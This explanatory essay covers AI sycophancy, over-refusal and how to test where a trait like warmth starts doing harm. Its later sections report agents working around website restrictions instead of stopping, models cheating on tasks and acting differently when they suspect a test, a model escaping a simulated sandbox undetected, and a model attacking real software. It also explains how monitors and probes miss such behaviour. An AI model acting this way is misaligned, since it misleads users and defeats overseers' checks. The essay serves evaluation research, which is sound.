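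OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic unintentionally. In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI says that it wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and relied too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published on 2 May, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They involved ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, more recent data and user feedback, including the new reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

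An invented example shows how a modest change in training can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 points from the main training signal and 4 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.2, and training makes honesty more likely. If they count for 45%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin. The two replies tie at 37.5%, and a developer who increased the weight in small steps might see little sign of a problem before reaching that point.

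If OpenAI's explanation is right, the episode looks more like kindness without enough honesty than like too much kindness. But the company changed several things at once, so the incident is not enough to tell which it was.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users and bad answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to encouraging results from users who had tried the update and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

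Those results came from an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with other users'. This kind of controlled experiment is a good way to find out which version people like. But if people like flattery, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. To detect the problem, the company needed to measure something else, such as whether the model corrected users who were wrong.

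If users tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement, ordinary training on their ratings will produce more of it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval and may exploit quirks in the people who rate it, but the sycophancy here did not require either.

The incident shows that a sycophantic model can pass a major developer's checks and reach a very large number of people. The number of people the update harmed is unknown, because no one has counted the users who made a worse decision than they would have with the old version.

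### Do chatbots approve more often than people do?

One unusually bad update is weak evidence of how ordinary chatbots behave. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025. It focused on what it calls social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user says, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

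The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human answer, from either an advice columnist or a popular Reddit comment. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer clearly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, clearly disapproved, or did neither.

According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a phrase repeated in news reports such as The Decoder's. The figure makes sense only as percentage points. Among the human answers that took a clear side, 39.1% approved, while the models averaged 87.4%. The models' rate is 48 percentage points higher and more than twice the human rate. A 49% increase would bring the human rate to only about 58%.

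These figures leave out most of the answers, because about 70% of them took no clear side. The team's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts needed to put them back in:

| Answers to requests for advice | Clearly approve (%) | Clearly disapprove (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 19 | 69 |
| Average of the 11 models | 25 | 3 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 2 | 79 |
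| GPT-5 | 39 | 4 | 57 |

Counted this way, the models approved about twice as often as people, a gap of 13 points instead of 48. The second column shows a more striking difference, with people about six times as likely as the models to tell the user he was wrong.

The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the last column combines neutral answers with answers that imply approval by helping with a plan without questioning it. The study's human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. They agreed on only 49% of answers when sorting them into four categories, but on 84% when separating only clear approval from clear disapproval.

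The human answers are also an unusual standard, because most are comments that Reddit users voted to the top, and voters may reward bluntness. One commenter told a man who wanted to win back a former partner that he was "word-vomitting" his needs onto her. His friends would probably have been gentler, so a model could be more approving than Reddit commenters without being more approving than a friend would be.

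The second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000. On average, the models judged that the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. In one of these cases, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

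The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared the poster about half the time. The result shows that the models often disagreed with readers, but not that they favoured the user. Showing that would also require knowing how often the models blamed posters whom readers had cleared. When the models could answer freely, they approved in 56% of the cases in which they took a clear side, only slightly more than half.

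The third test used 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful or irresponsible behaviour, such as a plan to copy a supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took a clear side, approval ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The models date from the same period and were trained in broadly similar ways, so this gap suggests that developers' choices matter a lot.

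### Complaints that a newer model was too cold

Users also object when a model seems to have too little warmth. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The table above suggests that a model can seem colder without being less approving. GPT-5 clearly approved of the user's actions in 39% of its answers to requests for advice, and GPT-4o in 19%. The order reversed for statements describing harmful behaviour. By the preprint's counts, GPT-5 clearly approved of 4% of these and GPT-4o of 15%. The comparison is rough, because Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, not the one users missed. Still, tone, approval of everyday choices and approval of harmful ones seem to have changed separately, so it is hard to describe these results as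 OpenAI turning down a single trait.

The complaints are good evidence of what some users wanted, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 should have been warmer. People attached to GPT-4o had more reason to speak up than people who preferred the new tone. People can also enjoy praise they know is empty, as the title of TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* suggests.

Warmth can also do good, so a developer can't assume that less of it is safer. A specialist interviewed by TechRadar says that validation helps people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. On this view, a good assistant would validate a user's grief over a break-up and also question their plan to turn up at their former partner's office. Making the assistant colder in general would take away the validation without guaranteeing that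 it questions the plan.

### How sycophantic were models in 2026?

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. Newer evidence points to less sycophancy on average, with large differences between models and topics.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, with rates of 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

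These rates count every conversation, including those that gave Claude nothing to be sycophantic about. If only a third of the conversations contained a doubtful plan or a weak idea, a 9% rate overall would mean that Claude was sycophantic in 27% of the conversations where it could have been. The same problem affects the comparison between topics. People may ask for reassurance more often about a partner than about a career, so Claude could behave the same way on both topics and still have a higher rate for relationships.

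*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

The lowest of these rates is about one response in 1,250, so language models do not inevitably give in to pressure. But a claim about squares should be easier to resist than a user's account of an argument with his wife, because the model can produce the right answer about squares but has only one side of the argument. That may be why Claude's rate was so high for relationships.

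FIGS, the 2026 test described earlier, is less reassuring, since it found recent models often sycophantic and rarely cold. The three studies define sycophancy differently and count it in different units, so one can't combine their results into a trend. Together, they suggest that the best models of 2026 hold firm on plain facts but are still too ready to take the user's side in personal matters.

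### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to find out how a sycophantic reply affects the person who gets it.

In the first two experiments, participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person asking for advice. In one story, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife cries for the rest of the day. Reddit readers had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either a reply that took the person's side or one that agreed with the Reddit readers.

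In the third experiment, participants chose a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. In every experiment, participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

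The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | First reading experiment (804 people) | Second reading experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
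| Wish to use the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller in the live chat, at about 10%. People already have opinions about their own quarrels, so a short conversation probably sways them less than it sways someone who has just read about a stranger's quarrel.

In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This may partly explain the difference, but the researchers did not vary it separately, so they could not test whether it did.

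These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict affects what people think about a conflict, because participants were randomly assigned a verdict. They are weaker evidence that flattery causes harm. In the live chat, participants rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Without a neutral group, the experiment can't show whether approval raised the ratings, disapproval lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to create.

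It is also unclear how often the chatbot's approval in the live chat was a mistake. The stories in the reading experiments came with a verdict from Reddit readers, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner. Some participants may have had little to apologise for, and a chatbot that insisted they had behaved unacceptably would have harmed them.

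Warmth itself may not be the problem. In the first reading experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite half of the replies to sound like a close friend without changing the verdict. The friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the live chat, both versions of the chatbot were instructed to be polite and empathetic, but their verdicts still had different effects.

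The user's judgement, then, seems to depend on what the chatbot endorses, not on how kindly it speaks. But training a model to be warmer can change its verdicts as well as its tone, as the warmth-training study found for factual questions. Still, the finding supports the hope that an assistant can be very warm without misleading people, as long as its verdicts stay honest.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not protect them from its influence either. In the second reading experiment, participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted its author less and rated the reply lower than those who believed a person had written it, but the verdict influenced them just as much. It had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

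### Agreeing, challenging and default chatbots

Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, but most people use a chatbot that nobody has told to take sides. Hall and Hart (2026) included such a chatbot in *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the experiment's design and main results.

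The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

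This fits a test in which Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chat experiment, without telling either model to take sides. Both endorsed users' actions about as often as the experiment's sycophantic chatbot did. So a person who took a quarrel to an ordinary chatbot of that period probably got responses close to those in the sycophantic condition.

The effects may still have differed somewhat. With about 146 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation or more, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

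Hall and Hart treat longer, more detailed replies as a sign of deeper thought, which they may be. But someone who meets an objection may also write more to defend himself, and can finish the conversation more certain than before. Cheng and colleagues' results count against this, since people who met disapproval felt less sure that they were right. Neither study followed participants long enough to find out whether those who were challenged made better decisions.

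A chatbot that always challenges the user would be no more useful than one that always agrees, because the user could predict either one's opinion before asking. Hall and Hart found that the level of agreement people enjoy most is higher than the level at which they think hardest, which is the same conflict OpenAI ran into with its ratings. This finding does not show that the best level of agreement is low.

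Developers can make models less agreeable fairly easily. Lee also describes an experiment in which Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti simulated 1,280 conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8%. Adding a step in which the model checked its own reply brought the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, so the effect on people is unknown. Such instructions may also make models less supportive of other users, since telling models to put accuracy first had that effect on most of those in FIGS.

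Some people act on chatbots' advice about their lives. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of the 449 (about 80 people, or one in 13 of everyone surveyed) said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Some of them may have been right to leave, or may have decided before they asked. The survey shows only that the kind of advice Cheng and colleagues studied often concerns decisions that are hard to reverse.

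### When caution goes too far

Most of the research on users has focused on agreeableness, but traits close to conscientiousness can also go too far. The most familiar complaint is that a model refuses harmless requests. For example, a system administrator who asks how to kill a process on a server, which means stopping a program, might get a lecture about violence. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it as the share of harmless requests that a model declines.

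A model that refused everything would never help a criminal, so a low rate of harmful answers means little without the over-refusal rate beside it. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a developer can choose between three invented settings:

| Setting | Dangerous requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 100 |
| Moderate | 95 | 999 |
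| Strict | 99 | 4,995 |

Moving from lenient to moderate caution stops five more dangerous requests but turns away about 900 more harmless ones, or about 180 for each dangerous request stopped. Moving from moderate to strict turns away about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one stopped. The benefit of more caution levels off while the number of harmless requests turned away keeps growing, so at some point more caution does more harm than good.

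The right level of caution depends on the danger, as Aristotle would have expected. Turning away 1,000 people with innocent questions may be justified if it stops one person who wants to make a biological weapon, but it is clearly not justified if it stops only one prank.

A model that refuses the system administrator's question has also misunderstood it, which is a different fault from being too careful. If the model could tell programs from people, it would refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing at least as many dangerous ones. Better judgement improves both columns of the table, whereas making the model more or less cautious overall improves one and worsens the other.

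Over-refusal also depends heavily on what people ask. A model that sometimes declines harmless medical questions, as Llama-70B did before its warmth training, may never refuse a request for a recipe.

### Agents that keep going when they should stop

Persistence is another part of conscientiousness, and people usually value it at work. In an AI agent, it can become a problem when the agent reaches a barrier it is not supposed to get past.

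*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and the company's own work. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

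This can be seen as too much conscientiousness. An employee who never leaves a job unfinished is valuable, but when the job requires a key he doesn't have, his determination may lead him to climb through a window. However, conscientiousness includes responsibility as well as productiveness, and a thoroughly conscientious employee would go back and ask for the key. On this reading, the models were very productive but not responsible enough, so the fault was again an imbalance between good qualities.

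The rival explanation attributes the behavior to training rewards rather than a personality trait. Developers train agents on large numbers of tasks and reward them for finishing. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and an unfinished one earns 0, whatever the reason. An agent that reports a restriction instead of finishing earns 0, while one that gets around the restriction and finishes earns 1. After enough training, the agent will tend to look for ways around restrictions, even if it is careless in every other respect.

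Penalties help only if the developer notices the workaround. Suppose an agent gains a point for an undetected workaround, loses a point if caught, and is caught with probability *p*. Working around the restriction then earns 1 − 2*p* points on average. If stopping earns nothing, it is the better choice only when *p* is above 50%, but if the agent earns 0.7 points for stopping and reporting honestly, that threshold falls to 15%. Rewarding agents for stopping at the right moment could therefore replace much of the close supervision that would otherwise be needed.

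The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is a general trait, the models that work around restrictions most often should also check their work more carefully and follow instructions more closely, and a developer who reduced the workarounds would get a less diligent agent. If the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, workarounds should be most common in tasks that resemble the training tasks, and rewarding honest reports of failure should reduce workarounds without making the agent less thorough.

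Anthropic's account doesn't show which explanation is right, because it describes incidents rather than comparing models trained in different ways. Other evidence gives some support to the second. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model cheated on programming tasks far more often. Desperation doesn't make a worker especially conscientious, so behaviour that looks like too much diligence may have more to do with pressure to finish. To test this, a developer could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, reward only one for reporting that it was blocked, and compare how often they work around restrictions and how carefully they do the rest of their work.

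## How to find the point where more of a trait does harm

To find the turning point, a developer has to raise the trait in steps and measure what happens, because nobody can infer it from a model's settings or from data on people. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure.

### A test in six steps

Suppose a developer wants to know how warm to make an assistant that answers health questions.

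1. Name the good that the trait is meant to serve, without mentioning the trait. Here it could be the share of users who finish with correct beliefs and a sensible plan. If the only aim is for users to find the assistant warm, no result could ever show that it is too warm.
2. Name the fault on each side, and decide in advance how bad each is relative to the other. A very warm assistant may agree with users' mistakes, and a cold one may be needlessly harsh.
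3. Make at least five versions that differ in warmth. Three could reveal a peak but would say little about where it is. Copies saved at different stages of training will do. One more copy, trained for just as long on replies in their original tone, shows how much damage comes from the training itself.
4. At every level, measure the trait, the good, both faults and general ability. Equal steps in training or steering strength may not produce equal steps in warmth. Ability matters because a drop in it suggests forgetting or collapse, but it isn't enough alone, since most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their scores on general knowledge.
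5. Locate the turning point and say how uncertain it is.
6. Repeat the test with users who are sad, mistaken or insistent.

The results might look like this invented table, with 1,000 conversations at each level.

| Level | Warmth (1–7) | Users with a sensible plan (%) | Agrees with a mistake (%) | Needlessly harsh (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 70 | 8 | 16 | 81 |
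| 2 | 3.5 | 74 | 10 | 10 | 81 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 76 | 13 | 6 | 81 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 75 | 19 | 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 69 | 29 | 3 | 80 |

Level 3 has the best result, but the margin of error on a difference between two levels is about four percentage points. The data show that levels 1 and 5 are worse than level 3, but not which of the middle three is best. It would take about 29,000 conversations per level to have a good chance of telling 76% from 75%. We can conclude only that the peak lies somewhere around a warmth of 3.5 to 5.5. The two-lines test is a safer check for a real decline than a squared term. General knowledge barely changes, so the drop at level 5 is not a collapse in overall ability.

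Pan and colleagues found that an AI judge's scores for single replies were too coarse to detect small changes in emphasis, so they had the judge compare two replies to the same question. The same method should help a developer compare neighbouring levels of warmth.

The last step can change the answer, because a level of warmth that is safe with a cheerful, well-informed user may be too high for someone else. In the warmth-training experiment, users' sadness widened the gap in errors. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested only questions that three small models could demonstrably answer. All three gave up more correct answers when a user pressed a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Pushback without any content had little extra effect. It changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 38.6% of questions, compared with 32.8% for a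 single stated opinion, and changed the other two models' answers less often than a stated opinion did.

### Better judgement or just more agreement?

Models with opposite faults can get similar accuracy scores. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that scored almost the same (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, including when it shouldn't have. They were about equally good at distinguishing cases that called for the tool from cases that didn't, but one needed to use it more and the other less.

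Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these qualities. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. Bias, written *c*, is how ready they are to say yes regardless. Dong and colleagues applied the theory to decisions about acting, but it works equally well for agreeing with users. If a model agrees with a share *H* of true claims and a share *F* of false ones, then

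*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is 1.64. A negative *c* means that the model leans towards agreement.

In this invented example, a model agrees with 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones before warmth training, and with 98% and 30% afterward. The last two rows show what the training might have done instead.

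| | Agrees with true claims (%) | Agrees with false claims (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 15 | 2.68 | −0.30 |
| After warmth training | 98 | 30 | 2.58 | −0.76 |
| If only bias had changed | 98.2 | 28.2 | 2.68 | −0.76 |
| If judgement had improved | 98 | 10 | 3.34 | −0.39 |

The trained model's results are very close to what a pure change in bias would produce. The model agrees more readily with both true and false claims and is, if anything, slightly worse at telling them apart. With 500 claims of each kind, the 0.10 fall in *d*′ could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 0.36. The 0.46 shift in *c* is well outside its margin of 0.18.

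A developer who measured only agreement would see progress, since agreement with correct users has risen from 95% to 98%, and users presumably like that. Overall accuracy can rise too. If nine in ten of users' claims are true, it goes from 94.0% to 95.2%, because the model gains three points on the many true claims and loses fifteen on the few false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. The two effects cancel when five-sixths of claims are true, so the change could easily raise the score on a test set made from ordinary conversations.

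The same theory gives a turning point. If *d*′ stays fixed, the best value of *c* is

*c* = log(*R*)/*d*′,

where *R* is the share of claims that are false times the harm of agreeing with one, divided by the share that are true times the harm of rejecting one. With nine true claims in ten and equal harms, the best *c* is −0.82, so the warmer model is close to ideal. If agreeing with a false claim does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the best *c* is −0.41, and the original model is better. If it does nine times as much harm, the best *c* is 0, and even the original is too agreeable. This is why the developer has to compare the faults before looking at the results, and why an assistant for medical questions should turn down its warmth sooner than one that recommends films.

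The formulas assume that a model's evidence for true claims and its evidence for false ones follow bell curves with the same spread. One pair of percentages isn't enough to test that, but five levels of warmth give five pairs, which would show whether *d*′ holds steady as *c* falls.

### Choosing a steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the steering strength in two steps. The developer first finds the highest strength at which the model does not visibly degenerate, for instance by ignoring the prompt. The developer then picks the strength below that cap that makes the trait most evident while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as how much worse the model may become at predicting ordinary text.

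This is quicker than trying strengths at random, and it should prevent collapse. But it can't find the point where a trait starts to do harm. In their theory, both the trait and the prediction error grow as the strength rises, so the second step always uses the whole budget. The size of the budget then determines the answer, and the rule doesn't specify that size.

A model can stay within its quality budget and still lose most of its tendency to contradict people. In the four-word example from the section on steering, a model chose the first word of its reply to someone with a mistaken belief. If the budget allows 0.5 of added prediction error, the rule gives a strength of about 1.29. At that strength, warm words make up 46% of first words instead of 10%, and the chance of opening with "No" falls from 50% to 14%.

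With real text the budget is even less sensitive, because it averages over many words. Suppose steering raises the prediction error by 5 on one word in a thousand, the word that decides whether a reply corrects the user, and doesn't change it on the others. The average error rises by only 0.005. Flattery is also ordinary text, so a model that flatters fluently doesn't look broken.

To fix this, the developer should keep the cap but change the second step. Among the strengths below the cap, the developer should reject any at which either fault exceeds its own limit, then choose the one that does the most good. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that the best strength varies with the prompt, so a single setting will be a compromise between users.

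### Tests that measure both faults

A test of sycophancy alone can't distinguish a discerning model from a stubborn one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, distinguished the two by giving models a suggested answer that contradicted their own. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, and it was correct on half of the questions.

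Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy sources' suggestions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. If the trustworthy sources' suggestions are the ones a model should adopt, the formulas above give a *d*′ of about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 5. By this rough measure, Sonnet 5 was better at telling strong support from weak, even though it looks much more sycophantic. It isn't necessarily the better model, since a model that already knows the answer has good reason to ignore a textbook that gets it wrong.

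Attempts to reduce sycophancy can make models stubborn. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this with 1,000 questions that the models had got wrong. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. A benchmark that counted only resistance to false claims would have missed the problem.

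The percentage of answers that change under pressure is a poor measure for the same reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. Some of those changes may have been improvements. A model that is right on 80% of questions, gives up 10% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones ends up as accurate as before. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models change their answers under pressure more often when the original answer was wrong, so a developer should report the rates for right and wrong answers separately.

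Reply length also affects the result. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that have no room to finish reasoning show a single tendency to change their answers, so suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With full replies, sycophancy and self-correction become separate tendencies, and self-correction is the larger effect. Many quick benchmarks ask for a single letter, which may make the trade-off look worse than it is in real conversations.

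Two faults can also cancel out. *BASIL* (2025) compared how much models changed their beliefs with how much the evidence justified changing them. When a model changed its beliefs too little, sycophancy usually brought it closer to the right belief by accident. Such a model might therefore seem to benefit from warmth training that would harm a model that changes its beliefs more readily.

### Audits and monitors

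Paired tests cover faults that someone has thought of, and developers also use AI systems to look for others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing (trying to provoke bad behaviour) alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. In Anthropic's automated audit, as cheema (2026) describes it in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an AI investigator examines each conversation with tools that show the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10. An audit like this could find a side effect of warmth that nobody had anticipated. To include that side effect in the dose-response curve, the developer would then have to write a test for it and run the test at every level.

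Some monitors use probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's activations for a pattern. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with probes in the first layer, before an AI reviewer. Probes suit a dose-response test because they take little enough compute to run on every reply.

They may not detect what their name suggests, though. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained sycophancy probes on pairs of conversations in which the user makes a true or a false claim and the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right." This prevents the probe from relying on the wording of the reply, but it could learn to detect false claims instead of the model giving in to them. It would then also flag conversations in which the model politely corrected the user. The researchers also kept only facts that a very small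 model judged correctly. A probe that works on those may fail on a quarrel between spouses, where the facts are in dispute.

A probe that detects a trait may not be useful for controlling it either. Pan and colleagues found that the directions that best detected a value in a model's activations were almost unrelated to those that steered it. Steering a model away from a trait might therefore leave the probe's reading unchanged, and lowering the reading might not reduce the trait.

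Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose 1% of replies are sycophantic, and a probe catches 95% of these but flags 5% of the others. Then only about one flag in six is correct. The probe is still good enough for comparing levels of warmth, provided its error rates are the same at each level.

Monitors also miss things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a monitor that reads an agent's actions but not its reasoning or activations. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Flattery is very different from escaping a sandbox, but the result shows that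 a monitor's error rate can change a lot from one model to the next.

### Ratings and judges that favour the fault

Users' ratings are a poor measure of whether warmth does good, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. Reward models trained on people's preferences have the same weakness. *PARROT* (2025) describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which such models favoured answers that matched users' beliefs. A test judged by a reward model will put the turning point too high, and may miss it entirely.

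General-purpose AI judges may share the preference. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that researchers typically measure sycophancy with an automated judge without checking it against how people see the behaviour. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a judge catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it flags 12.5% of all replies, the true rate of sycophancy is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%.

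The correction fails if the judge's error rates change with warmth. Suppose that at a higher level of warmth the true rate of sycophancy doubles to 20%, but the friendlier tone reduces the share of sycophantic replies the judge catches to 45%. The judge then flags 13% of all replies, almost the same as before, and the developer misses the increase. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions at every level of warmth. Giving the judge the correct answer in advance, where there is one, should also help.

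### When the model suspects a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would with real users. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

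A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's audit looked for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, even this figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These are quick results from one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

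OpenAI's researchers found the opposite pattern in tests of how agents respond to warnings and restrictions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in the tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in models that most often guessed the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

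The two findings may be compatible. In the added sentence, peralice told the model both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, which is closer to telling the model the purpose.

If a model treats a test of warmth as a test for sycophancy and corrects users more than it otherwise would, the test underestimates the harm from warmth and puts the turning point too high. If the model treats it as a test of bedside manner and corrects them less, the turning point comes out too low. A developer can roughly estimate this effect by running the test twice at each level of warmth, once with a sentence stating its purpose and once without. If the turning point is the same in both runs, awareness of the test probably doesn't matter much. If it differs, the developer should rely more on samples of real conversations.

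A model's belief that a situation is unreal doesn't excuse its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Flattery should count as evidence in the same way when an assistant thinks the user is fictional.

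### Stop earlier, train both sides or adapt to the situation

The easiest remedy is to stop earlier, by releasing a less warm version or lowering the steering strength. If warmth has mainly changed the model's bias, as in the invented example, this undoes most of the damage. In the test of five levels, moving from level 5 to level 3 cuts agreement with mistakes from 29% to 13% and raises harshness only from 3% to 6%. Where the curve is flat near the top, the lower end of the flat part is safer, because a decline at higher levels would be easy to miss.

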